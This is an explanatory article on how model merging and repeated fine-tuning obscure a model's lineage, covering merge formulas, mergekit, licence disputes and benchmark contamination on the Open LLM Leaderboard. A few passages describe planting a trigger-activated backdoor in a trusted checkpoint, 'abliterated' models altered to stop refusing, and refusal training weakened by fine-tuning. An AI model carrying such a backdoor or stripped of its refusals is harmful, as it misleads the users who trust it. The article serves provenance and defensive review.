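# How model merging and repeated fine-tuning obscure where an AI model came from

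## What a model's lineage is and why it matters

An AI model's lineage is the record of which earlier models went into it and what people did to each of them. Few developers now train a model from scratch. Most download a published model, change it and publish the result, which someone else may then change and publish again. After a few rounds, users can tell little from the latest version's name about where it came from.

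### Checkpoints, derivatives and the Hub

A language model or image generator is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the training data. A saved set of weights is called a *checkpoint*. A developer can save many checkpoints in a single training run, and each is a working model. A model is *open-weight* if its developer lets the public download a checkpoint, even if the data or code used to make it is private.

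Anyone who has a checkpoint can make another from it. In *fine-tuning*, a developer trains an existing checkpoint further, typically on a much smaller dataset chosen for one purpose, such as answering medical questions or writing in a particular style. The starting checkpoint is the new model's *base model*, and publishers on Hugging Face can enter it in a metadata field of the same name.

An *adapter* is a kind of fine-tune that takes less computation to train, because the developer leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights to add to them. In the usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the addition to each grid of weights is the product of two thin grids. Two thin grids sixteen numbers wide hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in a full grid of 4,096 by 4,096. An adapter file does nothing useful without its base model, so its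 publisher can hardly avoid naming that model. But a developer can also add the extra weights to the base model permanently and publish the result, which looks like any other full model.

*Quantization* stores a model's weights at lower precision so that they fit on smaller machines. It involves no training. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) uses a quantized copy of Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. The copy takes up 4.4 GB, while a model of that size normally takes roughly 15 GB, so it uses about five bits per weight instead of sixteen. A *merge* combines the weights of two or more checkpoints, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights, and usually involves no training either.

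Most of this exchange happens on the Hugging Face Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face. Its *Hub documentation* reports over three million models and a million datasets. The number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, and about 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. Each model is stored in a repository, a folder with a version history. Besides the weights, the repository may contain structured metadata and a *model card*, in which the publisher describes the model's purpose, its limits and, optionally, where it came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that the median card was 238 words long and the longest was about 2.8 million.

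The most popular base models have many descendants. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on the Hugging Face Hub, lists 134,553 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, including 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes and 9,564 quantized copies. The dataset shows no merges for any organisation, although the Hub has many, so it can't be used to estimate how common merging is. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives a total of 151,448, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba puts the figure above 300,000, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba may be counting models published elsewhere, but a twofold gap suggests that "derivative" is still loosely defined.

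Users often get a model from an intermediary rather than from its original developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of these intermediaries, who quantize, fine-tune and repackage the major base models. Any of them may fail to pass on information about the original model.

### Lineage as a graph

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) represents lineage as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points connected by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point is a model at one moment in its training, and each arrow is an operation that turned one set of weights into another. Loops cannot occur because a developer can only build from weights that already exist. A *parent* is a direct source of a model's weights, an *ancestor* is a direct or indirect source, and *siblings*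 share a parent.

The owner of a Hub repository can replace its files, so the same name may refer to one checkpoint in March and another in June. If a lineage records only names, readers can't tell which weights the next developer used.

For example, one developer might fine-tune a general-purpose base model, A, on medical text to get B, while another fine-tunes A on computer code to get C. Someone might then train B further on hospital letters to get D. The arrows from parent to child are A→B, A→C and B→D. Every model except A has exactly one parent, so the only route from D back to A is through B. This structure is a tree, and any family that grows by fine-tuning alone has it.

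Now suppose D's maker averages the weights of B and C instead. The arrows are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→D. D has two parents and two routes back to A, so the graph is no longer a tree. In the fine-tuning case, one line under each model ("parent: B") was enough to reconstruct the lineage. For the merge, the line "base model: A" would be true of D but would omit both of its parents, along with the medical text, the code and any licence conditions that came with either.

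Real families get much bigger than this. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which Laufer and colleagues mapped from Hub metadata, had 147 members over five generations. IBM's original had eighteen children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own. When Laufer and colleagues compared the traits of relatives across the whole Hub, they left out merges so that every family would be a tree, as this one is. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, exclude merges for the same reason. This omits part of many models' history, since developers alternate between fine-tuning and merging. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) likens this to programmers who branch off to try something and later reconcile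 their changes. Programmers' tools keep a machine-readable history of each reconciliation, but people who merge models rarely keep one.

### Weights, data and imitation

An arrow in the graph means that weights passed from one model to another. People also say that a model "comes from" another when only data or only behaviour passed between them. The difference matters because each kind of descent leaves different evidence.

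A quantized copy is one of the clearest cases of *weight ancestry*. Its publisher only converts the original's weights, without collecting data or querying the original. Even so, the original's training data still shaped the copy. Horwitz and colleagues state as a general rule that a model descended from others implicitly inherits their training data.

Models trained on the same data do not necessarily descend from one another. Tens of thousands of models have learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If two teams each train a classifier on it from their own random starting weights, the two models share *data ancestry*, but neither contains any of the other's weights or learned from the other's answers.

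In *distillation*, as the word is now mostly used, a developer sends many questions to someone else's model, collects the answers and trains a new model on them. The developer needs no access to the weights or the original training data. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of doing this on a wide scale. So far this is only an accusation. Even if it is true, comparing weights could not confirm it, because distillation leaves nothing in the weights for such a comparison to find. Bin Adil and Aamir state this limit for their own tool. Distillation overlaps somewhat with data ancestry, because the imitated model wrote part of the new model's training data, and a complete record of that data would list that model as a source.

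Public debate tends to confuse imitating a model's outputs with reusing its weights. Hsiao (2026) observed in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American firms complain about Chinese rivals imitating their models, while prominent American developers build products directly on Chinese open models. The complaint is about outputs, whereas the products use the models' weights. Calling both "copying" doesn't establish which evidence or which contract applies.

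### What a user needs lineage for

Licence terms are the most immediate reason lineage matters, because a customer who does not know which model a product was built on cannot ask whether the product complies with that model's licence. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display attribution prominently if they use it in a commercial product (Tech Newsday, *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*). In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched Composer 2, a model built on Kimi K2.5, without mentioning Kimi in the interface. Moonshot's engineers at first raised a possible licence violation, but Moonshot then said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

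The licence label on a model's own page is also not a safe substitute for knowing its lineage. Laufer and colleagues found that labels shift from restrictive licences towards permissive ones over successive generations of models, sometimes departing from the parent model's terms.

The second use of lineage is to trace training data. If an ancestor was trained on private records, or on questions from a test now used to rank its descendants, then those descendants were indirectly trained on them too, whatever data their own publishers added. Often, a user who knows every ancestor still does not know what data they were trained on, because it is undisclosed or unavailable. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of Hub downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

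Safety is harder, because a model's behaviour can change at any step. A base model's developer may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, and a later fine-tune can unintentionally weaken that training. Lineage lists the steps after which somebody ought to have tested the refusals, but it does not show whether they survived. Ogawa and colleagues cite work by Tan and others (2025), who found that hostile prompts optimised against a pretrained model succeed more often on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised on unrelated models. Ogawa and colleagues stress that the direction of descent matters. A flaw in a parent passes to its child, but a flaw that first arises in the child's training is not evidence of a flaw in the parent.

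A model's stated lineage also gives people other models to compare it against. Ogawa and colleagues describe a company that pays a vendor to fine-tune a particular base model and can access the result only through an online service. They say the company has good reason to check that the delivered model and its later updates descend from the agreed base. The comparison can be more direct when the weights are open. In September 2024, a publisher marketed a model called Reflection-70B as a breakthrough fine-tune. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, members of the public discredited the claims by comparing its weights with those of other models, which they could do because the other models' weights were available to download.

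### Four releases that look alike

A model's page on the Hub might have a weights file, some benchmark scores and a paragraph of description. The publisher may have built openly on someone else's model, neglected to document the parent model, hidden it on purpose, or planted harmful behaviour in the weights. The page can look much the same in every case.

A record of a model's lineage can depend on when someone checked, because developers sometimes disclose the base model only after the launch. In September 2026 the Saudi company HUMAIN released an Arabic model, humain-m3. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) recounts that the first announcement called it a "100% Saudi" model. Readers noticed that it had the same dimensions as M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax (428 billion weights in total, 23 billion active at a time), and the man who had announced it then clarified that it was built on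 M3. HUMAIN's press release (2026), dated the day after the launch, names MiniMax as the developer in its headline.

A model's stated lineage can be wrong through carelessness alone. Ogawa and colleagues list omitted entries, wrong entries and re-uploads by third parties as ordinary causes, and such lapses can be hard to tell from evasion. In March 2026, the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as the largest high-performance model in Japan. Within hours, according to Huxiu, developers found a DeepSeek model type in its configuration file. Huxiu treats the model as built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight family. The configuration entry alone would be weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes a model's architecture and not the source of its weights. OpenLLaMA, for example, has the same architecture as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently.

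Outsiders seldom have the evidence to show that a developer hid a model's origin deliberately. The Llama3-V project of 2024 comes fairly close to a clear case. Bin Adil and Aamir describe it as substantially copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The case of Cursor's Composer 2 is less clear. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer routed Cursor's network traffic through his own computer and found Kimi's name in the model identifier. Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, which might suggest secrecy, but leaving the name visible suggests the opposite, and Cursor's co-founder said that not mentioning Kimi was a mistake. In a dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro model, Huawei denied that the model was derived from Qwen, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

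In the harmful case, someone takes a trusted checkpoint, trains in a *backdoor* (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) and uploads the result under an ordinary description. This person doesn't need to hide the parent model, and correctly naming a reputable one would make the upload look safer. A complete and truthful base-model field therefore doesn't prove that the model is safe.

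By the same reasoning, a blank field is poor evidence of malice. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often malicious publishers leave the field blank than honest ones do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one upload in 10,000 is malicious, that every malicious publisher leaves the field blank and that half of the honest ones do. A blank then raises the chance of malice from one in 10,000 to about one in 5,000. If malicious publishers prefer to fill the field in, a blank could lower that chance. Bin Adil and Aamir write that a missing tag "is just missing", and their tool flags a conflict only when the weights contradict a publisher's explicit claim.

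Without a known parent, it is also harder to clear a model of suspicion. A reviewer who has the parent can subtract its weights from the release to see exactly what changed, or run both models on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Ogawa and colleagues note that a backdoor detector by Zhong and Raghunathan (2026) relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them. A reviewer without the parent has to rely mainly on testing the release alone, and a backdoor is built to pass such tests unless the tester happens to use the trigger. How much a reviewer can conclude from comparing the two models depends on what the publisher says the file is. If it is supposed to be a plain quantized copy, rounding should account for every difference, and any other change needs an explanation. In a fine-tune, any of the weights may have changed for legitimate reasons, so the reviewer can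 use the differences only to decide where to look.

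## How merging and repeated fine-tuning obscure a model's history

A reviewer has to identify a release's parent before comparing the two. Merging makes this harder because a merged model usually has at least two parents, which may be merges themselves, and the merging software doesn't require anyone to record them.

### Who merges models, and why it works

Merging is an ordinary technique, and using it isn't a sign that a developer has something to hide. A developer with one model that is good at medicine and another that is good at conversation can combine them into a single model that takes no more compute to run than either one. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as a mainstream part of language-model development.

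Large laboratories merge models too. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, cite several examples from 2025. Cohere found in its work on Command A that a merged model can keep much of its parents' ability in their own fields, though it does not surpass them there. Another team studied merging during pretraining, before any fine-tuning. For the Granite embedding models, developers merged models with different training objectives to make a teacher for distillation. Comparing weights might never reveal which models were merged to make a student's teacher. Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, merged both small and large models, combining up to eight at sizes from one billion to 64 billion weights.

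Developers nearly always merge models fine-tuned from the same base, because averaging the weights of unrelated models usually produces a model that doesn't work. The units within a network's layers have no natural order, so swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Two models trained separately from scratch therefore end up with their units in unrelated orders, and averaging them position by position mixes units that do different jobs. Fine-tunes of one base mostly avoid this problem because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little and leaves each unit in its place.

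Song and Zheng bound how much averaging two models can increase the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The loss of a fifty-fifty average exceeds the mean loss of its two parents by at most L/8 times the squared distance between the parents' weights, where L is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. Halving the distance cuts this maximum increase to a quarter. So if a plain average works well, its parents probably came from one family. Researchers have built methods that reorder the units of unrelated models before averaging, but Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Arcee’s MergeKit* that few people had adopted them.

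### mergekit and the files it writes

mergekit is the standard tool for merging language models. Charles Goddard, a former NASA and Apple engineer, wrote it after finding that most of the leading papers on merging came without code, according to Arcee AI, the company that later hired him and took on the project. The tool needs little hardware. The instructions for Arcee AI's *mergekit* say that it can run entirely on an ordinary processor, and Goddard and colleagues report that people have made thousands of models with it.

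The user writes a merge recipe in YAML, a plain-text settings format, listing the models, the method and the proportions. A proportion can be one number for the whole model, or a list that mergekit stretches across the layers so that the early layers come mostly from one parent and the later ones from another. mergekit then writes a folder with the merged weights, a copy of the recipe and a generated model card.

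mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq* is an example of such a folder on the Hub. The repository takes up 16.1 GB, of which the recipe accounts for 433 bytes and the card for 1.13 kB. Its only listed contributor is an account called MergeKitBot. The odd name comes from a web interface that lets people merge models in a browser. In the code of Hugging Face's *mergekit-gui*, the program names an untitled merge by joining "mergekit", the method and seven random letters. If the user supplies no access token, it uploads the result to the shared mergekit-community account. The name therefore gives only the tool and the method, and the file list does not show who made the merge. Someone who downloads mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-hsnmwrx* has to read the recipe to learn that one parent is an "abliterated" model, meaning that somebody altered it to stop it refusing requests.

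Uploaders can change either file. Under Arcee AI's instructions, they may edit the generated card, rewrite it or leave it alone. They can also delete the recipe, because the model runs without it. The Hub's version history doesn't show changes made before uploading, but it does show later ones, such as knifeayumu's updates to both the card and the recipe for *Rocinante-12B-v1-nemo-sunfall-v0.6.1-SLERP*.

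A card can be incomplete even if nobody edits it. The card generator, in a version by Goddard (2024), fills the base-model field only with parents that it can identify as Hub repositories. If someone fine-tunes a model privately and merges it from a folder on their own computer, the card's text will mention the folder, but the base-model field will list only the public parents. The field also gives repository names without version identifiers. But a parent loaded from a local folder sometimes gets a more exact record. The card for bruhzair's *prototype0.4x97* gives the base as a path in a download cache, and the path includes a version identifier.

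Comments in a recipe are even weaker evidence. The recipe for *mergekit slerp ebgdloh* on Hugging Face combines UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 with Kunoichi-DPO-v2-7B, but according to its comment, the outer layers come from Hermes and the middle ones from WizardMath. Arcee AI's *mergekit-gui* comes with an example recipe for merging Hermes and WizardMath, so the user probably replaced the model names in the example and left the comment. The recipe for mrcuddle's *arcee-fusion-lumaid-12B* has a comment about a second stage with a model called absolute-heresy, but the recipe never loads that model, so a reader can't tell whether the second stage took place.

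### What each merge method does to the parents

In the formulas below, B is a base model, W₁ to Wₙ are fine-tunes of it, and M is the merged model. The task vector δᵢ = Wᵢ − B is the set of changes that fine-tuning made to B's weights.

Linear averaging is the simplest method:

M = w₁W₁ + w₂W₂ + … + wₙWₙ, where the proportions w add up to 1.

Since every Wᵢ equals B + δᵢ, the same merge is B + w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. It contains all of the base B, but scales down each fine-tune's changes δᵢ by its weight wᵢ. This makes a merge's model family easier to identify than the particular fine-tunes that went into it.

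Task arithmetic works on the changes directly:

M = B + λ(α₁δ₁ + α₂δ₂ + … + αₙδₙ).

Here αᵢ sets how much of each task vector to add, and λ scales the total. If the products λαᵢ add up to 1, the result is identical to a linear average, and no test on the weights could show which method the developer used. A developer can also make an α negative to remove an ability. The subtracted model is still an ancestor, since its weights went into the calculation, but a tester would expect the merged model to show less of that model's skills than the base does.

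SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, combines two models along an arc:

M = [sin((1−t)θ) / sin θ]·W₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ]·W₂.

θ is the angle between the two lists of weights, and t runs from 0 (all W₁) to 1 (all W₂). The average of two lists that point in different directions is shorter than either of them. At right angles it is only 71% as long. SLERP avoids this shrinkage, as tianpan.co's *Model Merging in Production* (2026) explains. Fine-tunes of one base are usually much closer together than that, and then the two methods barely differ. At an angle of 10 degrees, an even SLERP multiplies each parent by 0.502 instead of 0.5. Goddard and colleagues used both methods to merge Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2, and the two results scored within half a point of each other on all six benchmarks. SLERP leaves about as much of each parent as averaging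 does.

TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) tries to stop fine-tunes from cancelling each other out. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes and setting the rest to zero. For each weight it then picks a direction, up or down, according to which has the larger total, and discards the changes that go the other way. In Hitit and colleagues' version, the method finally adds up what is left, divides by the number of parents and adds the result to the base:

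M = B + (λ/n)(δ₁′ + δ₂′ + … + δₙ′), where δ′ is a task vector after trimming and discarding.

Suppose three fine-tunes changed one weight by +3, −2 and −2 thousandths, all large enough to survive trimming. The total is −1, so the method discards the +3 and, with λ at 1, changes the weight by −4/3, or about −1.33. A plain average would have changed it by −0.33. None of the first parent's change remains in this weight, but its change to the next weight may have been kept, so no single percentage describes its share of the whole model. Where trimming removed every parent's change, the merged model has the base model's original value.

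DARE (drop and rescale) discards changes at random and enlarges the survivors to compensate:

M = B + λ[α₁(m₁ ⊙ δ₁) + … + αₙ(mₙ ⊙ δₙ)] / (1 − p).

Each mᵢ is a random list of zeros and ones, p is the fraction dropped, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.02 has a nine in ten chance of becoming 0 and a one in ten chance of becoming 0.2, so its average stays at 0.02. Dropping changes this way can leave a clearer trace of the parents than averaging does. In a two-parent merge at that setting, 81% of weights keep the base's value, 18% carry a change from exactly one parent and only 1% carry changes from both. If λ and α are 1, someone with a candidate parent could look for positions where the merge's change from the base is ten times the candidate's, allowing for rounding. Rerunning the recipe won't reproduce the file unless the user fixed the random seed, because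 each run otherwise drops different changes. Somebody at Merge Crew, a group on the Hub, had to add a seed to the group's own example recipe.

A passthrough merge copies layers from one or more models and stacks them without averaging their weights. The result is often a model of unusual size, which is why people also call it a frankenmerge. Goddard and colleagues give Goliath-120b as a popular example, and say that the makers of SOLAR-10.7B used the same operation as a first step. A smaller passthrough merge on Hugging Face takes its first sixteen layers from arco-2-openhermes. Until someone trains the merged model further, each layer is an exact copy, so anyone with the right parent can match the layers one by one. The unusual number of layers also suggests where to start looking for the parent.

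In a mixture of experts, each layer contains several alternative blocks and a small router that selects which to use for each piece of text. mergekit can assemble one from ordinary models. According to its documentation on GitHub, one model supplies the attention weights, which relate the words of a text to each other, and others supply the expert blocks. mergekit can set up the router using sample prompts the user provides for each expert, or fill it with random numbers for later training. The expert blocks are copied from the parent models, so they're as easy to match as the layers in a passthrough merge, but the merged model doesn't keep the attention weights of the models used as experts.

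### How much merging helps

Most early tests of merging used models with clearly separate skills. Models on the Hub often have overlapping training, and fine-tuning may have changed the same weights in opposite directions. Hitit and colleagues tested merging under these conditions, using four base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) and twelve public fine-tunes of each. For every base, they drew fifteen random groups at each size of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes, plus one group with all twelve. They merged each group by six methods and tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks.

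Only a quarter of the fine-tunes beat their base on average accuracy, and the mean change was a loss of 1.11 percentage points. Merges made with task arithmetic beat the base more often as they combined more models. Across the four bases, 49% of two-model merges, 88% of four-model merges, and every merge of six or more models beat the base. Merging all twelve fine-tunes gave an average gain of 1.02 points, though that figure comes from only one merge per base.

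The newer methods did less well. With twelve models, TIES and Model Stock, which sets its proportions by the angles between the fine-tunes, each gained 0.13 points. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which first break the changes down into their main directions, lost 2.36 and 5.36 points. Adding a step called Subspace Boosting to task arithmetic gave the largest gain at twelve models, 1.07 points, but lost 4.52 at two. The result for TIES partly reflects its settings. Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of changes and scaled them down to a tenth, so the merged models could differ little from the base. But they chose those settings after tuning, which suggests that less restrictive ones did no better.

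Task arithmetic probably did well here because it came close to plain averaging. The settings Hitit and colleagues report would add up the full task vectors, but in their discussion they describe the method as averaging them, and the merged models stayed close to the base however many fine-tunes went in. According to the older instructions on *mergekit*'s GitHub page, the tool rescales the proportions to total 1 by default, which would explain the difference. Averaging shrinks changes that are unique to one fine-tune and keeps those that several share.

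Hitit and colleagues also conclude that task arithmetic usually beats the best single fine-tune. This finding is less secure because their table shows between 17% and 75% of single fine-tunes beating the best one, which is impossible by their own definition of "best". Their comparison with the base models does not depend on this table.

None of this counts against the planned merges laboratories make. When Hitit and colleagues merged mathematics models with medical ones, the result did nearly as well in each field as a merge of specialists in that field alone. For random collections of fine-tunes, though, the gains from task arithmetic grew with the number of parents. A hobbyist who wants an extra point of accuracy therefore has a reason to merge a dozen models, all of which become parents of the result.

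### Two histories with the same weights

Let A, C and D be three fine-tunes of the base B. One developer averages the first two:

M₁ = 0.5A + 0.5C.

Another developer mixes the result with D:

M₂ = 0.6M₁ + 0.4D = 0.3A + 0.3C + 0.4D.

Someone who had never heard of M₁ could get the same weights by merging A, C and D in one step, in the proportions 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. So could someone who first combined C and D in the ratio 3 to 4 and then mixed 0.7 of the result with 0.3 of A. Nobody can tell from the weights alone which of these histories is the real one. The difference might matter to a user because, if M₁ was used, it had a maker and possibly a licence, and someone may have tested it and found a fault.

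The same problem applies to earlier generations. If A is an even merge of E and F, then 0.3A equals 0.15E + 0.15F, and the weights do not show whether A ever existed.

Rounding can still distinguish the two histories. In the two-step history, mergekit saves M₁ at limited precision before the second merge, so the last digits of some weights will differ from those of a one-step merge. Someone with exact copies of A, C and D and the same software could run both recipes and see which one reproduces the file. Quantizing the model or training it a little further would destroy this evidence.

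The ambiguity is just as complete for task arithmetic, provided every step subtracts the same base. It is also complete for passthrough merges, because if M₁ copied its layers from A and M₂ copied them from M₁, they are still A's layers. SLERP hides the merge history slightly less well. A chain of SLERP merges still produces a weighted sum of A, C and D, but the multipliers depend on the angles between the models, so they add up to slightly more than 1 and vary from one grid of weights to the next. A one-step linear merge could imitate this only if someone set separate proportions for every grid, which is hard to imagine anyone doing by hand.

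With TIES, the order of merging changes the result. For the weight that A, C and D changed by +3, −2 and −2, merging all three at once gave −1.33. If a developer merges A and C first, TIES keeps the change with the larger magnitude, +3, and halves it to +1.5. Merging that with D keeps the −2 and halves it, for a final change of −1. If the developer merges C and D first, the result is −2. Merging that with A keeps the +3 and halves it, for a final change of +1.5. Anyone who has the three parents can calculate these outcomes for millions of weights and see which history fits. But TIES also destroys information that averaging would have kept. In the last case, C's and D's changes can't be recovered from this weight because many other values for them would also have given +1.5.

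DARE leaves a different sign of repeated merging. If both rounds drop 90% of changes, the surviving changes from the first round's parents are enlarged a hundredfold, while those from D, which joined in the second round, are enlarged only tenfold. The proportions in the recipe would alter these figures, but in the same way throughout the model.

### Counting ancestors

A two-parent merge has two ancestral slots. If both parents are also two-parent merges, it has four, and after k rounds of merging it can have up to 2ᵏ. The shares in a linear merge add up to 1, so with 2ᵏ slots the average share is 2⁻ᵏ, whatever proportions people used. Five rounds give up to 32 slots averaging about 3% each, and ten rounds give up to 1,024 averaging about 0.1%.

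Rounding can erase shares this small. Many recipes save weights in a sixteen-bit format called bfloat16, in which the numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0039 apart. In an invented example, fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.5 to 0.523. After five rounds of equal merging, that ancestor contributes 0.023/32, or about 0.0007, which is less than a fifth of the smallest step the format can record in that range. A pattern may still be detectable across millions of weights, but not in a single weight.

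Real family trees are usually more lopsided. If each round adds one new model to the previous merge, k rounds give only k + 1 slots. If each merge weights its two models equally, the newest model has a half share and the oldest two have 2⁻ᵏ each. Some makers number their successive merges. For example, jaspionjader's *slu-28* uses slu-23 as its base. The same ancestor can also fill several slots. *Slush FallMix 12B* on Hugging Face merges two models with "Sunfall" in their names, and the recipe for one of them, *ChatWaifu Wayfarer Sunfall*, includes nemo-sunfall-v0.6.1. The number of slots is therefore an upper limit on the number of different ancestors.

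One chain on the Hugging Face Hub shows how a model card can omit most of a model's ancestors after only three merges. The first merge, mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-uegcctd*, combined MN-Slush with ChatWaifu_12B_v2.0. The second, mergekit-community's *Slush-ChatWaifu-Rocinante-sunfall*, combined the result with a model by knifeayumu that, judging by its name, is a SLERP merge of Rocinante and Sunfall. The third added Magnum-Instruct-DPO-12B. The third model's card lists only two parents, Magnum and the second merge, although the repository names alone point to five ancestors. There are also earlier ancestors, since crestf411, who made MN-Slush, describes the Slush models as a "multi-stage custom merge", and ChatWaifu has a mergekit tag.

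The third model's generated card also omits facts about its ancestors that were public at the time. mradermacher, who published a quantized copy of ChatWaifu, lists seventeen training datasets and a licence that bars commercial use, but the card includes no datasets or licence. The generator never copies these details from the parent models, so they can be missing without anyone having removed them.

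A user who follows the links can still reconstruct much of this chain, and the recipes show that average shares would be misleading because the mix varies by layer. All three merges used SLERP with the same curve, setting t to 0 at the first and last layers, 0.5 a quarter of the way in from each end and 1 in the middle. The first and last layers should have passed unchanged from MN-Slush through all three merges. Around the quarter points, roughly half of the final model comes from Magnum, a quarter from knifeayumu's merge and an eighth each from MN-Slush and ChatWaifu. Near the middle, nearly everything comes from Magnum and almost nothing from ChatWaifu. If someone deleted one of the intermediate repositories, its recipe would be lost too, and the next model's card would have a dead link for half of the ancestry.

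### Fine-tuning after a merge

So far every weight in the merge has come from the parents by some fixed rule. Fine-tuning ends that. If a developer trains the three-way merge further, the result is

M₃ = 0.3A + 0.3C + 0.4D + f,

where f is the change that training made. There is no correct way to divide f among the parents. It depends on the new data and on the merged weights as a whole, because at every step the training program calculates its next adjustment by running the entire model. If A had been different, f would have been different too, but not by 30% or by any other amount that someone could read off from f afterwards. The shares still describe the merge that training started from. They no longer describe the finished model.

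The extra change also makes the shares harder to estimate. If A is a medical model and the developer trains the merge on medical text similar to A's training data, part of f may resemble A's task vector. An analyst who looks for the proportions that best fit M₃ would then overestimate A's share by counting some of the effect of the later training as A's contribution.

When developers alternate between merging and fine-tuning, the order of the steps becomes uncertain as well. Suppose somebody fine-tunes M₁ by f before the second merge. The result is

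0.6(0.5A + 0.5C + f) + 0.4D = 0.3A + 0.3C + 0.4D + 0.6f.

An analyst who has A, C and D and knows the proportions can subtract them to recover 0.6f. This remainder could be a larger change that someone made to M₁ before the second merge scaled it down, or a smaller change that someone made to the finished merge. In the first case, the training data came from whoever fine-tuned M₁, and the person who published the final model may never have seen it.

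## Merged models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 2023 to 2025

Late in 2023, merges of merges began to fill the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, then the best-known ranking of open models. Some of their ancestors had been trained on questions from the tests used for the ranking. Users and maintainers spent the next few months working out which models were affected, mostly by reading model cards and following links by hand.

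### Why merging paid

Hugging Face launched the leaderboard in the summer of 2023, and it quickly became the standard way to compare open language models, according to *benchmarks 201*, Latent Space's interview with the leaderboard's lead maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier. The maintainers ran every submitted model through the same tests with the same settings. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes an early version with four tests. By December there were six: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a passage), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), Winogrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The main ranking used the average of the six scores.

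The leaderboard's questions were public because the maintainers wanted anyone to be able to reproduce the results. They had intended it for comparing pretrained models and training methods, and hadn't expected it to become a worldwide ranking. By June 2024 about 300,000 people were using it each month, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Some were looking for a model to download, so a place near the top could bring an unknown maker an audience.

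Merging the current top scorers was a cheap way to reach the top of the leaderboard. It took no training, and Hugging Face evaluated the results on spare capacity in its research cluster. Fine-tuning a merge afterwards was also cheap, and the maker of one such model, MistralTrix-v1, needed only about an hour on a single rented processor. But makers couldn't tell from the scores whether a parent model was good at the tasks or had been trained on the test questions, so if they picked parents by score, they would tend to pick contaminated ones.

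### Test questions in the training data

The leaderboard's discussion threads are numbered sequentially, and links to individual comments encode the time of posting, so the order of events is fairly certain. natolambert posted an early warning in thread 361, *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. UltraFeedback is a preference dataset, which gives better and worse answers to the same prompts. Developers use such datasets for direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model to favour the better answers. Some of UltraFeedback's prompts came from TruthfulQA, so any model tuned on the full dataset had been trained on test questions. natolambert named one such model, Zephyr-7b-beta, and said that the research institute AI2 was building another. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models and later closed the thread for inactivity.

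Discussion had grown angrier by mid-December 2023, when users in thread 444, *[FLAG] fblgit/una-xaberius-34b-v1beta*, challenged a model whose maker, fblgit, credited its scores to an unexplained method called UNA. The maintainers ran a contamination detector on the model, got 0.99 for GSM8K and flagged it. fblgit then ran the detector on the models it was derived from, Yi-34B and a fine-tune of Yi-34B, and argued that the contamination came from them. Fourrier's summary of 15 December puts their result at 0.94. The flag stayed, and fblgit eventually agreed that it should. Fourrier had explained that a flag meant a model's scores were dubious, not that its maker had cheated.

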